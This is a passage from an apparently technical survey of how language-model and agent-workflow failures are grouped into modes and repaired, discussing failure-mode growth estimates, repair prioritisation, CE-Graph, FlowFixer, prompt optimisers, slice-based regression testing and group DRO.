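Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue that language models also fail in a few recurring ways, so that a small collection of repairs can cover most failures as long as the model works in a fixed setting. They distinguish four levels:

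- *failure events*, the individual errors, such as each of A's 60 misread dates;
- *categories*, the labels researchers give them, such as "wrong date";
- *latent modes*, the true underlying groups, such as the dates that the parser swaps;
- *interventions*, the repairs, such as a rule that every date must spell out the month.

Arbuzov and colleagues use the categories as a proxy for the latent modes, since only the categories are easy to count. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how good this proxy is.

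Their central assumption concerns how fast new modes turn up. After T failures in one setting, the number of modes discovered is at most

min(A + σ ln T, |C|)

where |C| is the total number of modes in that setting, and A and σ are constants. To estimate σ, they set A to zero and divide the number of categories in a published list by the logarithm of the number of failures behind it. ErrorAtlas has 17 categories, and 17 / ln 10,000 is about 1.85. Lists of coding and mathematics errors give values from 0.87 to 1.6.

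The formula implies that discovering q modes takes at least exp((q − A)/σ) failures. With σ = 1.85, discovering five more modes takes exp(5/1.85), or about 15, times as many failures, and discovering ten more takes about 220 times as many. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that these multipliers hold only if the number of discovered modes grows as fast as the upper limit. If it does, new modes appear at a rate of σ/T, the same decline that Adams saw in IBM's software.

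The paper also considers a domain with an endless sequence of failures, where no finite set of repairs that handles the earlier ones also handles the next. It shows that no finite set of repairs can then bring every mode below a chosen error rate, which follows almost directly from the assumption. This result concerns the worst mode, not the average, so such a domain can still be worth repairing. For example, if the modes cause 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of all failures, repairing the first ten leaves only about 0.1% of the failures.

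Arbuzov and colleagues are more optimistic about a fixed setting, where the kinds of task, tools, users and tests stay the same. They approximate the share of failures in the m largest of |C| categories as ln m / ln |C|. With 17 categories, the top five should hold 57% of failures and the top ten 81%. The percentages that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report for ErrorAtlas add up to 54% and 84%, close to the approximation. But a team would have to repair ten of the 17 categories to cover more than 80% of failures, which are spread much more evenly than in Microsoft's crash reports.

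Arbuzov and colleagues suggest planning for about 50 repairs for each setting. But their formulas apply to each difficult decision, and an agent makes many in one run. With 50 such decisions and a 1% error rate on each, only 61% of runs would succeed.

### How much the evidence supports

The figure of 15 depends heavily on its assumptions. With σ = 0.87, the lowest value in the paper's range, five more modes would take about 310 times as many failures. The number of modes might instead grow as a power of T, the way the number of different words grows with the length of a text. A power curve through ErrorAtlas's 17 categories at 10,000 failures gives T^0.31, and five more modes would then take only 2.3 times as many failures. Arbuzov and colleagues discuss this alternative and concede that category totals at a single sample size can't show which of the two is right. They propose taking larger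 and larger samples of failures from one setting and plotting how many modes each contains. As of their paper, nobody had published such a plot for language models' errors.

ErrorAtlas is also an odd choice for measuring how many modes exist. ErrorMap prompts the language model to aim for the maximum of 25 categories. With σ = 1.85, the formula reaches 25 at about 740,000 failures. Beyond that, the count would stay at 25 whatever the failures were like. Counting ErrorMap's deeper layers too would give many more modes for the same failures.

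Arbuzov and colleagues also cite ErrorAtlas as evidence that the categories are stable across 83 models. But ErrorAtlas's list of categories came from the models' pooled failures, so every model's failures were sorted into the same categories by design. "Missing Required Element" occurred in 82 models and "Tool/API Usage Error" in only 19, probably in part because the models did not all take the same tests. Testing stability would require building a separate list for each model and comparing the lists.

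Wen and colleagues (2024) examined 14 models and found that two types of error accounted for 86.35% of failures on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. AssertionErrors made up 63.64% and NameErrors 22.71%. Python raises an AssertionError when a condition that should hold does not, and HumanEval uses such conditions to check answers. Any program that runs but returns a wrong result can therefore end in an AssertionError, whether the model misread the problem, chose a bad algorithm or was off by one, so the label gives little information beyond the fact that the program failed the test.

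A NameError is more useful because it means the program used a name it never defined, as when the model forgets to import a library. Wen and colleagues' repair method cut NameErrors from 22.7% to 2.3%. So the part of the 86% that can guide repair may be closer to a quarter of all failures.

### ProbeLLM and the number of clusters

ProbeLLM, the program by Huang and colleagues, searches for failures instead of waiting for them to occur in a fixed test. It starts from benchmark questions and has a language model write new ones, either on topics it has not yet covered or as small variations on an earlier question. To choose which earlier question to build on, it gives each one the score

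p + β √(ln N / n)

where p is the share of its follow-up questions that the tested model got wrong, n is the number of follow-ups so far, and N is the same number for the question one step up the tree. The second term favours questions that the program has rarely tried. With N = 20 and β = 0.5, a question with six failures in ten follow-ups scores 0.87. One with a single failure in two scores 1.11, so the program builds on that one next.

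Across 12 models, the number of failure clusters correlated with the average error rate at 0.864. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with higher error rates tend to have more diverse failures. A simpler explanation is that a clustering program finds more clusters when it has more failures. For the four models whose cluster sizes they report, the average cluster held between 10.6 and 13.6 failures, while the number of clusters ranged from 10 to 19. The number of clusters was therefore roughly the number of clustered failures divided by 12. Clustering the same number of failures from every model would show whether the failures still differ in diversity.

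The choice of questions also affects whether a model appears to have a few big problems or many small ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on the existing benchmarks formed two clusters, with an average of 114 failures each, while its failures on ProbeLLM's questions formed 11, with an average of fewer than 14. Neither result shows how concentrated its failures would be in ordinary use. ProbeLLM also keeps returning to questions that have produced failures, so a cluster can be large partly because the program went back to it often.

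### Estimating the failures nobody has seen yet

A team can estimate how much its list is missing without knowing how many modes exist. Suppose it has sorted 200 failures, and 12 kinds occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the share of failures that belong to kinds not yet seen:

n₁ / N = 12 / 200 = 6%

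Of the 200 failures, 12 are of a kind that doesn't occur among the other 199. A failure is therefore new relative to the rest about 6% of the time, and the next failure should be new about as often. Because only 12 kinds occurred just once, the 6% estimate has a margin of error of at least 3 percentage points either way. If the system fails on 10% of its tasks, unseen kinds of failure should occur on about 0.6% of tasks.

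The calculation also provides a quick check of the logarithmic assumption. If the number of modes grows as A + σ ln T, the next failure is a new mode with probability σ/T. Setting this equal to n₁/T gives σ = n₁, so the number of modes seen exactly once should stay close to σ however many failures the team collects. With σ = 1.85, there should be about two such modes, not 12. If σ is 12 in this system, finding five more modes takes exp(5/12), or about 1.5, times as many failures, and the team should keep reading traces.

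Bad sorting can make the estimated share of unseen kinds of failure too high or too low. In the Office tests, 4.4% to 10% of the reports were the only ones in their buckets, which would normally suggest that this share of crashes came from undiscovered bugs. Glerum and colleagues instead assumed that all these reports were misfiled, because real bugs had always turned up more than once in ten years of very large samples. Broad categories can make the estimate too low. The rarest named category in ErrorAtlas has about 49 errors, so no named category has just one, and the estimate is zero. The estimate also assumes that the failures are independent draws, and it doesn't measure how harmful the unseen ones would be.

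### The largest, the most severe and the easiest to fix

Microsoft's programmers start with the largest bucket to help the most users per unit of work. CE-Graph, Zhang and colleagues' repair program, also starts with the largest failure mode. This is the right order if every failure does the same harm and every mode is equally easy to fix. The table shows an invented agent, with 10,000 tasks a month, for which neither is true.

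| Failure mode | Failures a month | Cost of each | Share a fix would remove | Days of work | Saved a month | Saved per day of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete answers | 400 | £5 | 20% | 10 | £400 | £40 |
| Misread dates | 200 | £20 | 75% | 4 | £3,000 | £750 |
| Malformed output | 150 | £10 | 100% | 1 | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Payments to the wrong account | 5 | £1,000 | 80% | 20 | £4,000 | £200 |

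The largest failure mode, "incomplete answers", is the worst one to fix first because it probably has many different causes, so one fix removes only a fifth of those failures. Wrong payments do the most harm, and fixing them eventually saves the most money, but it takes a month of working days. In the first five days, the team could fix the malformed output and the dates, which would remove 300 of the 755 failures and save £4,500 a month. It should then fix the payments.

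Ranking by size still works when a few bugs cause most of the failures and a programmer can fix each one completely. One supplier of Windows kernel software addressed its 20 most reported problems within 30 days of joining the programme. Over five months, as users installed the fixes, its share of all kernel crashes fell from 7.6% to 3.8%.

The share of failures that a fix would remove is the hardest column to fill in beforehand. Arbuzov and colleagues collected 28 results that give some idea of it. Failures that a program can check mechanically are usually the easiest to remove. For example, constrained decoding eliminates malformed output by letting a model choose only words that fit a required format. When a model wrote programs to do its calculations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, calculation errors fell from 30% of its failures to none. Of the remaining failures, 62%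 were reasoning errors and 36% were misunderstood questions, neither of which accurate calculation can fix. In a test called DebugBench, giving a model the results of running its code helped with syntax and reference errors but not with logic errors.

A fix can also introduce new errors. Adams therefore thought that once code had hundreds of months of use behind it, the typical user was better off installing most fixes only after running into the problem. Suppose a defect causes one failure in a million tasks, and its fix has a 2% chance of introducing a new defect that causes one in a thousand. The expected number of new failures is 0.02 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 20 per million tasks, so the fix is worth installing only if the original failure is more than 20 times as harmful as a new one. Anyone ranking the savings in the table should first subtract the expected losses from new failures.

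If a software update changes a bug's bucket label, the old bucket stops growing and a new one appears, so a team may think it has fixed the bug and that a different one has arrived. Microsoft calls this *failure shift*. The team can guard against this mistake by also checking whether the total number of failures has fallen.

### One fix for several modes

The table has one fix per mode, but many fixes affect several modes at once. A tool that lets a model run Python code can help with arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and date calculations. Arbuzov and colleagues treat the choice of fixes as a *weighted set cover* problem. If a team can afford m fixes, it should choose the set I that maximises

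Σᵢ pᵢ × max rᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of failures in mode i, rᵢⱼ is the share of that mode that fix j would remove, and the maximum runs over the fixes j in the set I. Here is an invented example with three possible fixes.

| Failure mode | Share of failures | Removed by running Python | Removed by constrained decoding | Removed by a date-parser patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 30% | 60% | 0% | 90% |
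| Malformed output | 25% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Arithmetic | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Unit conversion | 15% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing fields | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| All failures | 100% | 48% | 30% | 27% |

A team that fixes the failure modes from largest to smallest would patch the date parser first and then add constrained decoding, which would remove 57% of failures in total. Letting the model run Python and adding constrained decoding would remove 78%. Once the model can run Python, the date-parser patch adds only 9 percentage points, because running Python already prevents most of the date failures.

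With dozens of possible fixes, checking every combination takes too long. It is simpler to pick the fix that removes the most errors, then the one that removes the most of the remaining errors, and so on. For this formula, the result is at least 63% as good as the best possible set, and usually much closer.

The formula counts failures without weighing their harm, which a team can correct by multiplying each pᵢ by the harm of a failure in that mode. It also treats every fix as requiring the same effort, and assumes that when two fixes address the same mode, only the more effective one helps. If they work independently, fixes that remove 60% and 50% of a mode would together remove 80%. If both are instructions in the same prompt, they may interfere with each other, as Arbuzov and colleagues note. And because rᵢⱼ can't be negative, the formula can't represent a fix that makes another mode worse.

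### Rare catastrophic failures

Ranking failures by expected harm requires an estimate of how often each one happens, and a team may have no such estimate for the worst failures. Suppose an agent could wipe a customer's database, at a cost of £5 million, but has never done so in 10,000 test runs. If the true probability were 3 in 10,000 per run, the chance of seeing no such failure would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. The tests therefore can't rule out an expected loss of £1,500 per run. All the failures in the earlier priority table together cost £1.25 per task. To show with 95% confidence that the database failure costs less than that, the team would need about 12 million runs without one.

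Ladkin reaches a similar limit for conventional software. Even the best statistical testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in about 100,000 hours (11 years) of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, examines critical software that must be far more reliable than this. Ladkin summarises their argument as saying that testing can make someone confident that software fails less than once per million hours only if they were already that confident before the tests began.

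Microsoft could find very rare bugs because it had so many users. It used error reports to isolate some bugs in Windows NT and Office that had existed for more than five years and occurred too rarely to reproduce in a laboratory. Few teams that build agents can get error reports from a billion computers, and waiting for reports is a poor plan when a single failure costs £5 million.

It makes sense to set aside part of the repair budget for rare, serious failures and choose among them by severity alone. Testers can look for them in simulations or with unusual inputs, but the resulting counts don't show how often the failures happen in normal use. A team can also limit the damage without knowing what would cause the failure. If an agent has no permission to delete a database and can't get around the restriction, it won't wipe the data by misreading an instruction, calling the wrong tool or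 failing in a way nobody has seen yet.

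## Repairing an agent workflow one failure mode at a time

CE-Graph, a repair program by Zhang and colleagues, tries to shrink an agent workflow's failure distribution by repairing the largest failure mode, running the workflow again, and then repairing whichever mode is now the largest. Its developers also ran it without the step that clusters failures, so their experiments are some of the most direct evidence of how much grouping failures adds to a repair.

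### One round of CE-Graph

In each round, the program works as follows:

1. It runs the current workflow on the training tasks and collects every failure.
2. A language model names the faulty node in each failed run and writes a short error message, and the program turns the two into a failure signature.
3. The program fits a Gaussian mixture model with five to ten components. It chooses the number with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra components.
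4. It picks the component with the largest weight, which isn't always the densest.
5. A language model proposes five edits to repair that failure mode.
6. The program tries each edit on the same ten failures, drawn at random from the mode, and counts how many now end in a correct answer.
7. It permanently applies the edit with the highest count.

The edits come from a fixed library of operators. For instance, RevisePrompt rewrites the instructions of one node, and InsertNode adds a step to the workflow. Users can extend the library for their own field. An expert took about half an hour to add two operators for mathematics and about an hour to add three for programming.

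After each round, CE-Graph also scores the workflow on a separate validation set, but uses these scores only to decide when to stop. It stops once the scores have barely varied over five rounds, or after 20 rounds. As written, the algorithm applies the best of the five edits even if that edit repaired only one failure in ten. It also never undoes an edit that lowers the validation score, and it returns the last workflow instead of the one that scored best. A team that reimplements CE-Graph could easily change all of this.

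### How much the clustering adds

Zhang and colleagues tested CE-Graph with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. CE-Graph's workflows averaged 86.23% over five benchmarks, compared with 83.59% for the best rival, MaAS, and about 78% for a single call to the model. Roughly three quarters of the lead over MaAS comes from two benchmarks, MATH (55.91% against 51.82%) and the short programming tasks in MBPP (88.10% against 82.17%). On the other three, CE-Graph leads by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Today's leading models solve nearly all such problems in one call, so these results are weak evidence of how well CE-Graph would work on the long tasks that agents now attempt.

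To measure what each part contributes, the researchers removed one part at a time.

| Version | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens (thousands) | HumanEval accuracy | HumanEval tokens (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full program | 55.91% | 1,210 | 94.26% | 955 |
| Without clustering | 51.25% | 1,190 | 91.50% | 940 |
| Without testing the edits | 49.10% | 1,250 | 89.75% | 980 |
| Without the edit library | 47.35% | 1,310 | 87.20% | 1,050 |
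| Without early stopping | 53.50% | 1,850 | 93.80% | 1,520 |

A single call to gpt-4o-mini scores 46.29% on MATH. The full program adds 9.6 points, and the version without clustering adds 5.0, about half as much. Removing the tests of candidate edits lowers the score more than removing clustering does, and without the edit library the workflow is barely better than a single call. The library probably matters so much because it contains human knowledge about what tends to help, such as adding a verification step to a mathematics workflow.

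Removing clustering lowers the MATH score by 4.7 points, removing testing lowers it by 6.8, and removing the library lowers it by 8.6. These losses add up to about twice the total gain, so they can't be treated as each part's share of it. The parts depend on one another, since even a perfectly chosen group of failures doesn't help if the program can't turn it into a working edit.

The table has no error bars, and the clustering result could be less solid than it looks. Only about 16 of the HumanEval problems were used for testing, so each problem is worth about 6 points. The 2.8-point loss without clustering is less than half a problem in a single run. On MATH, if the test set had 500 problems, the 4.7-point loss would have a 95% margin of error of up to about 6 points either way. The margin would be narrower if both versions mostly solved the same problems. The paper's discussion of costs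 also gives CE-Graph's accuracy on MATH as 53.5%, which is the score of the version without early stopping.

The paper also describes the version without clustering only as lacking the clustering module. A more informative comparison would give the program groups of the same size drawn at random from all the failures. If random groups worked as well, the benefit would come from considering several failures at once, not from their similarity.

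The version without early stopping used over 50% more tokens and ended with lower accuracy on both benchmarks. The accuracy differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that some of the later edits broke more than they repaired. That would contradict Zhang and colleagues' description of each applied edit as a net improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the finished workflows transfer well to other models and datasets. Both results tables label CE-Graph's transfer figures "target projections", so they aren't evidence of transfer. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version makes no claim about it.

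### The best of five small samples

Ten failures are a small sample, and picking the highest of five scores exaggerates how good the winning edit is. If each of the five edits would really repair half of the mode, each repairs five failures out of ten on average, but the best of the five scores averages 6.8. Trying all the edits on the same ten failures, as CE-Graph does, usually makes this exaggeration somewhat smaller. The program may still choose a good edit, but estimating how much of the mode that edit repairs requires a fresh sample of failures.

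Some failed tasks would pass on a second attempt without any edit, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Other repair programs use this variation. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) runs every problem several times to collect more kinds of error. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) pairs a failed run with an earlier success on the same task so a language model can compare the two.

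The variation can lead CE-Graph to credit edits that do nothing. Suppose every failure in a mode has a one-in-five chance of passing on a retry. Five edits that change nothing would each appear to repair two failures out of ten on average, and the best of the five would appear to repair about 3.5. CE-Graph would then apply a useless edit and record a repair rate of about 35%. A simple remedy is to rerun the unedited workflow on the same failures as a sixth candidate, which adds ten runs to the 50 that CE-Graph already makes. If the unedited workflow passes three and the best edit passes four, there is little reason to apply the edit.

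In the paper's case study, the MATH example, an edit reportedly resolved 85% of the quadratic-equation failures but raised accuracy by only 4.2%. One candidate edit inserted a verification step, but the winning edit told an existing node to check its factorisation with FOIL, the rule for multiplying out two brackets. The 85% can't be the winning edit's score on ten failures, because that score would be a multiple of 10%.

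If the initial workflow was about as accurate as a single call, resolving 85% of the mode should have added nearly 14 points. The reported gain is consistent with an edit that resolved only 26% of the mode, or with one that resolved 85% but caused new failures on nine or ten problems in every hundred. According to the case study, the workflow also ended up with a self-check branch. Revising a prompt can't add a branch, so the account may combine several rounds.

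### Tasks that passed before the edit

CE-Graph tests its edits only on failures, so it can't detect *new failures*, which are tasks that passed before an edit and fail after it. Suppose a workflow fails on 130 of 1,000 tasks, and 39 of those failures belong to its largest mode. Edit X repairs 80% of that mode but breaks 5% of the 870 tasks that used to pass. Edit Y repairs 60% and breaks nothing. X removes about 31 failures and adds about 44, while Y removes about 23. CE-Graph would probably choose X, because X does better on the ten failures used to test the edits. The risk grows as a workflow improves, since fewer failures remain to repair and more passing tasks can break.

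Rerunning 60 randomly chosen passing tasks would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one of X's new failures. A program could save effort by doing this only for the winning edit.

The results show that CE-Graph's edits help overall, because test accuracy counts new failures as well as repaired ones. Zhang and colleagues also plot the failure mass outside the target mode over five runs and describe it as flat and minimal. In another experiment, they collected an unoptimised workflow's failures on three sets of mathematics problems and retried them after each of 20 rounds. The share repaired by CE-Graph rose steadily. AFlow's share went up and down, which they attribute to later changes undoing earlier repairs. This experiment can detect undone repairs, but it leaves out every task that passed at the start.

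Some prompt optimisers check for new failures before they accept an edit. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes one called SkillOpt, which edits an agent's written instructions and keeps an edit only if the score on a separate set of tasks strictly improves. If the set is small, this rule can still reject good edits and accept bad ones. An edit that repairs four tasks in the set and breaks two on average will be rejected by chance about 27% of the time. One that repairs two and breaks four on average will be accepted about 15% of the time.

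Such checks also take a lot of compute. GEPA, the optimiser that rewrites prompts after reading traces, repeatedly scores candidate prompts on a whole validation set. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) presents variants that used 20 full validations instead of GEPA's 30. One of these variants had the best result in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, so at least some of GEPA's checking seems unnecessary.

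### Repairs with and without a diagnosis

Ma and colleagues measured new failures directly, using the workflows in their AgentFail dataset. Four language-model agents attempted the repairs, each handling one stage. The researchers then reran the repaired workflows on the 1,080 inputs that had originally passed.

| Information given to the agents | Failures repaired | Passing inputs that then failed |
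| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither location nor root cause | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Location only | 34.9% | 8.4% |
| Location and root cause | 66.8% | 2.8% |

If these rates held across the whole dataset of 307 failures and 1,080 passing inputs, one round of repairs without a diagnosis would fix 50 failures and cause 150 new ones. Repairs with a full diagnosis would fix 205 and cause 30. Some inputs probably failed on the rerun by chance, but this would have affected all three settings about equally, so chance can explain at most about 2.8 points of the 13.9%.

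Human annotators supplied the locations and root causes in this test. Ma and colleagues' automatic methods are far less reliable, at 65.8% for locations and 45.6% for causes. Suppose the 45.6% figure applies whenever the location is right, a partly correct diagnosis helps as much as in the table, and a wrong one does no harm. Automatic diagnosis would then give a repair rate of about 38%. The true rate could well be lower, because a wrong diagnosis may send the agents to a node that was working properly.

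How much a diagnosis matters depends on the kind of failure. The agents often repaired formatting and encoding errors without guidance, but they did much worse at repairing badly designed prompts when they didn't know the cause. Faults in a workflow's structure, such as wrong dependencies between nodes or a poor division of the task, took more attempts to repair, and those repairs succeeded less often. Missing input checks were an exception, since adding a check is usually enough. Repairs succeeded more often at code and template nodes than at nodes that use a language model or an external tool.

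*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, a program that makes the diagnosis itself. For each node, a language model writes statements that code can check. In a travel workflow, for example, the itinerary must not be empty, the node that produces it must run after the one that fetches the travel guide, and the plan must fit the budget. FlowFixer treats the nodes that violate the most statements as most likely to be faulty, and gives extra weight to early nodes because their errors can spread further. It then chooses one of 16 root causes, each linked to a repair strategy, and writes a patch.

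Before running a patched workflow, FlowFixer checks the patch for obvious faults. In one case, a patch inserted an input checker but left the next node connected to the old starting point, so FlowFixer rejected it. These checks caught 84.6% of the patches that didn't work, and 99.7% of the patches they rejected would have failed.

FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of 443 failures, made up of the AgentFail dataset and 136 failures from a third platform, n8n. The next best method, ReCreate, repaired 59.4%, and GEPA repaired 58.8%. FlowFixer found the right node in 84.4% of cases and the right cause in 87.9% of those, so it found both in about 74% of all failures.

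The 71.3% may be somewhat too high. FlowFixer's list of causes draws partly on the AgentFail study, whose failures make up most of the test. FlowFixer also keeps trying patches until one works or it runs out of attempts, which makes lucky passes more likely. If a failed case passes on one retry in ten without any repair, at least one of five attempts will succeed 41% of the time. The evaluation doesn't include a rate of new failures, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 66.8% and 2.8% in the table.

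FlowFixer stores lessons from earlier repairs and retrieves the relevant ones when a new failure arrives, without clustering the failures. Removing these lessons lowered the repair rate from 71.3% to 48.4%, almost as low as the 47.0% that resulted from removing the checkable statements and the standardised traces behind them. This suggests that a program can benefit from similar failures without first dividing them into groups. However, the AgentFail failures come from only ten workflows, so some of the stored lessons may describe almost the same fault.

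### Grouping errors before rewriting a prompt

CE-Graph's results table omits GEPA, and FlowFixer's includes GEPA but not CE-Graph. The closest comparisons between grouping failures and reading them a few at a time come from programs that improve a single prompt. According to *ContraPrompt* (2026), GEPA reads its traces one by one, without comparing a failure with a success on the same input. *ESPO* (2026) describes GEPA as reflecting on three random errors at a time. If a failure mode causes a quarter of all errors, a random sample of three will contain two or more errors from that mode only 16% of the time. GEPA's language model will therefore often treat a recurring error as a one-off.

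Singh and colleagues built ETGPO, a program that groups all the errors first. A language model reads the failed traces in batches, finds where the reasoning first went wrong, and assigns each trace to an existing category or a new one. ETGPO drops every category that occurs in only one problem, because a problem that fails in every run could otherwise look like a common failure mode. It then writes advice for the largest remaining categories, with a wrong and a correct example for each, and adds all the advice to the prompt at once.

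With GPT-4.1-mini answering the questions, ETGPO averaged 69.08% over six benchmarks, compared with 67.71% for GEPA and 66.12% for the original prompt. It also used only about a third as many tokens as GEPA to produce its prompt. Most of its lead over GEPA comes from two benchmarks, the logic test FOLIO (3.5 points) and the mathematics competition HMMT (2.6 points), which has only 30 test problems. The published error margins of about 1.3 points measure variation between runs, so they don't show how ETGPO and GEPA would compare on other problems.

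The saving in tokens is the clearer result, and it comes partly from skipping the repeated validation that takes up much of GEPA's budget. The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute to grouping, because ETGPO also differs from GEPA in collecting errors over several runs and writing all its advice in one step. Some of the advice is also so general that it might help with almost any calculation mistake, even without grouping. For example, the first category in one mathematics prompt is "Algebraic or Geometric Calculation Error", and the advice is to write out every step and check the result.

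ESPO also sorts all its errors at once, into three to seven patterns, and suggests a fix for each. In one example, a model had misjudged the sentiment of 16 tweets. It had labelled four factual sports reports as positive because of words like "wins", and ESPO suggested treating factual reporting as neutral. In four other tweets, it had labelled rankings as neutral, and ESPO suggested treating rankings as positive even when stated factually. A tweet reporting that a team has won and moved into the top five falls under both rules, so repairing one pattern could create failures in the other. An optimiser that tests each rule only on its own four errors would miss this conflict.

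*Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) describes a program that clusters written diagnoses into 10 or 20 groups and reports only those with more than 10% of the diagnoses. If the failures are spread evenly, no group qualifies and the program has nothing to target, which is correct when the failures are unrelated. CE-Graph has no such threshold. The researchers also count how many rounds in a row each failure topic remains active. A topic that persists after several repairs may have more than one cause.

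Other recent programs group failures in ways that suit a changing system. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) compares each new failure with the descriptions of existing clusters and starts a new cluster only if none fits, so a team can follow the same cluster from one round to the next. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) finds the parts of the workflow that appear most often in failed traces and picks at most five representative traces for each, avoiding repeats. This leaves fewer traces to read, but a team that wants to know how common each failure is still has to count the traces the program left out.

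### Failures hidden behind other failures

When an agent fails early in a task, that failure can hide others that would have come later. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Aegis*, where they repaired the tools that agents use instead of the agents themselves. They analysed 142 failed runs in five settings, including airline bookings, a file system and medical records, and changed the tools to prevent the most common failures.

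In the medical setting, the agents often failed because a tool returned only part of a patient's record and they didn't notice. The researchers changed the tool to report how many records existed and how many it had returned. With GPT-4.1, failures from incomplete searches fell from 10 to 0 in 30 tasks. But the agents now read much more data, and four tasks failed because they exceeded the limit on tokens or turns, which had not happened before. Total failures therefore fell by only six, from 11 to 5. In the airline and retail settings, similar repairs exposed cases where the agent ignored the user's instructions.

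Such *masked failures* differ from new failures because the task was already failing before the repair, so they don't make the system worse. But they do make a mode's size a poor predictor of how much repairing it will help. CE-Graph handles them reasonably well because it counts a failure as repaired only if the final answer is correct, and it collects all the failures again in the next round, when a newly exposed mode can become the target. A program that repairs all its modes at once from a single list, as ETGPO does, can't address failures that its own changes expose.

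Song and colleagues designed their changes using 30 tasks from each setting and tried them on 20 others. Success rates rose by an average of 11.8% on the tasks they had analysed and 7.0% on the unseen ones. A smaller gain on unseen tasks is expected when people design repairs around particular failures. However, a smaller model specially trained for agent work improved more on the unseen tasks (8.8%) than on the analysed ones (3.3%). Chance probably has a large influence on both comparisons, but the changes clearly helped with unseen tasks.

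### Checking a change slice by slice

Rerunning every passing task after every edit is the surest way to find new failures, but it can cost more than the repair. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose which tests to run first. They argue that one failed test isn't enough to reject a change, because a language model's output varies, while the average over all tests can hide a decline on one kind of task. They therefore divide the tests into slices and look for those on which the new version does worse.

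CASPER forms the slices from the old version's runs. It uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate groupings, to look for slices whose members behave alike and either mostly pass or mostly fail. A few members can then represent the rest. For an agent that fixes software bugs, the measures of behaviour include how often the agent moves between stages such as exploring the code and testing a change. After an edit, CASPER runs the representatives on the new version, estimates how much each slice's probability of failure has increased, and ranks the slices by that increase.

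Suppose 900 tasks, in 45 slices of 20, passed before an edit. The edit adds an instruction to double-check every date, which makes the agent run out of time on 15 of the 20 tasks in a slice of long documents. The team can do 200 reruns. If it picks them at random, it will find three or four of the 15 new failures and may not notice what they have in common. Rerunning two tasks from each slice takes only 90 runs and has a 95% chance of finding at least one new failure in the damaged slice. Even if 3% of the other tasks fail by chance, only two or three other slices will show a failure. The remaining 110 runs are enough to finish six slices, so the team can finish the ones with failures and see that the damaged slice has far more than the others.

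Muse and colleagues report that CASPER's slices had more consistent results than slices from a Gaussian mixture model or HDBSCAN, and that their members were at least about as similar to one another. CASPER also found the damaged slices earlier than a random order did, for every dataset and testing budget they tried. However, a random order is a weak baseline, and they tested the method only on agents that fix software bugs. Teams would have to write their own program to extract the behaviour measures from each agent's logs.

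The method works best when the failures an edit causes are concentrated in a few slices. If an edit breaks 5% of the tasks in every slice, the 90 representatives will contain four or five failures scattered over different slices, compared with two or three from chance alone. No slice will stand out, although the edit has caused about 45 new failures. Comparing the overall pass rate before and after the edit is a better test for failures spread this evenly.

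## Repairing a trained model on its weak groups

If one prompt makes a workflow fail, an engineer can rewrite that prompt and leave the other steps alone. A trained classifier is harder to repair, because the same weights produce its mistakes and its correct answers, and further training can change any of its predictions. After finding a weak group, an engineer can make its examples count more in training, collect more examples like them, or add a separate correction for inputs of that kind.

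### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, instead looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and the sum adds up the losses of those examples.

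Suppose 95% of the training photos belong to a common group and 5% to a rare one, and the model has a single weight θ. The loss is θ² on the common group and (1 − θ)² on the rare one, so no value of θ minimizes both.

| What training minimises | θ | Loss, common group | Loss, rare group | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Worst group's loss, true groups | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
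| Worst group's loss, random groups | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Worst group's loss, one cluster 20% rare | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

With the true groups, the rare group's loss falls from 0.90 to 0.25, but the average loss rises about fivefold. With random groups, each group has the same 95-to-5 mix, so the worst group's loss is the average loss and nothing changes. In the last row, a cluster contains all the rare photos and four common photos for each rare one. Even this poor cluster helps, though much less than the true groups.

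*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) identified another difficulty, which arises with large networks. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly, so the training loss is close to zero even for the worst group, which leaves group DRO nothing to improve. The network still performs badly on new data from the rare group. Group DRO worked when the researchers combined it with early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large weights. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

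### GEORGE: clusters in place of group labels

Group DRO needs to know which group each training example belongs to. GEORGE, a program that Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) present in *No Subclass Left Behind*, guesses the groups by clustering. It predates Domino and most other slice discovery methods, and works as follows:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, it takes the activations of the network's second-to-last layer and compresses them to one or two numbers.
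3. Within each class, it clusters the images, trying two to ten clusters and keeping the number with the best silhouette score.
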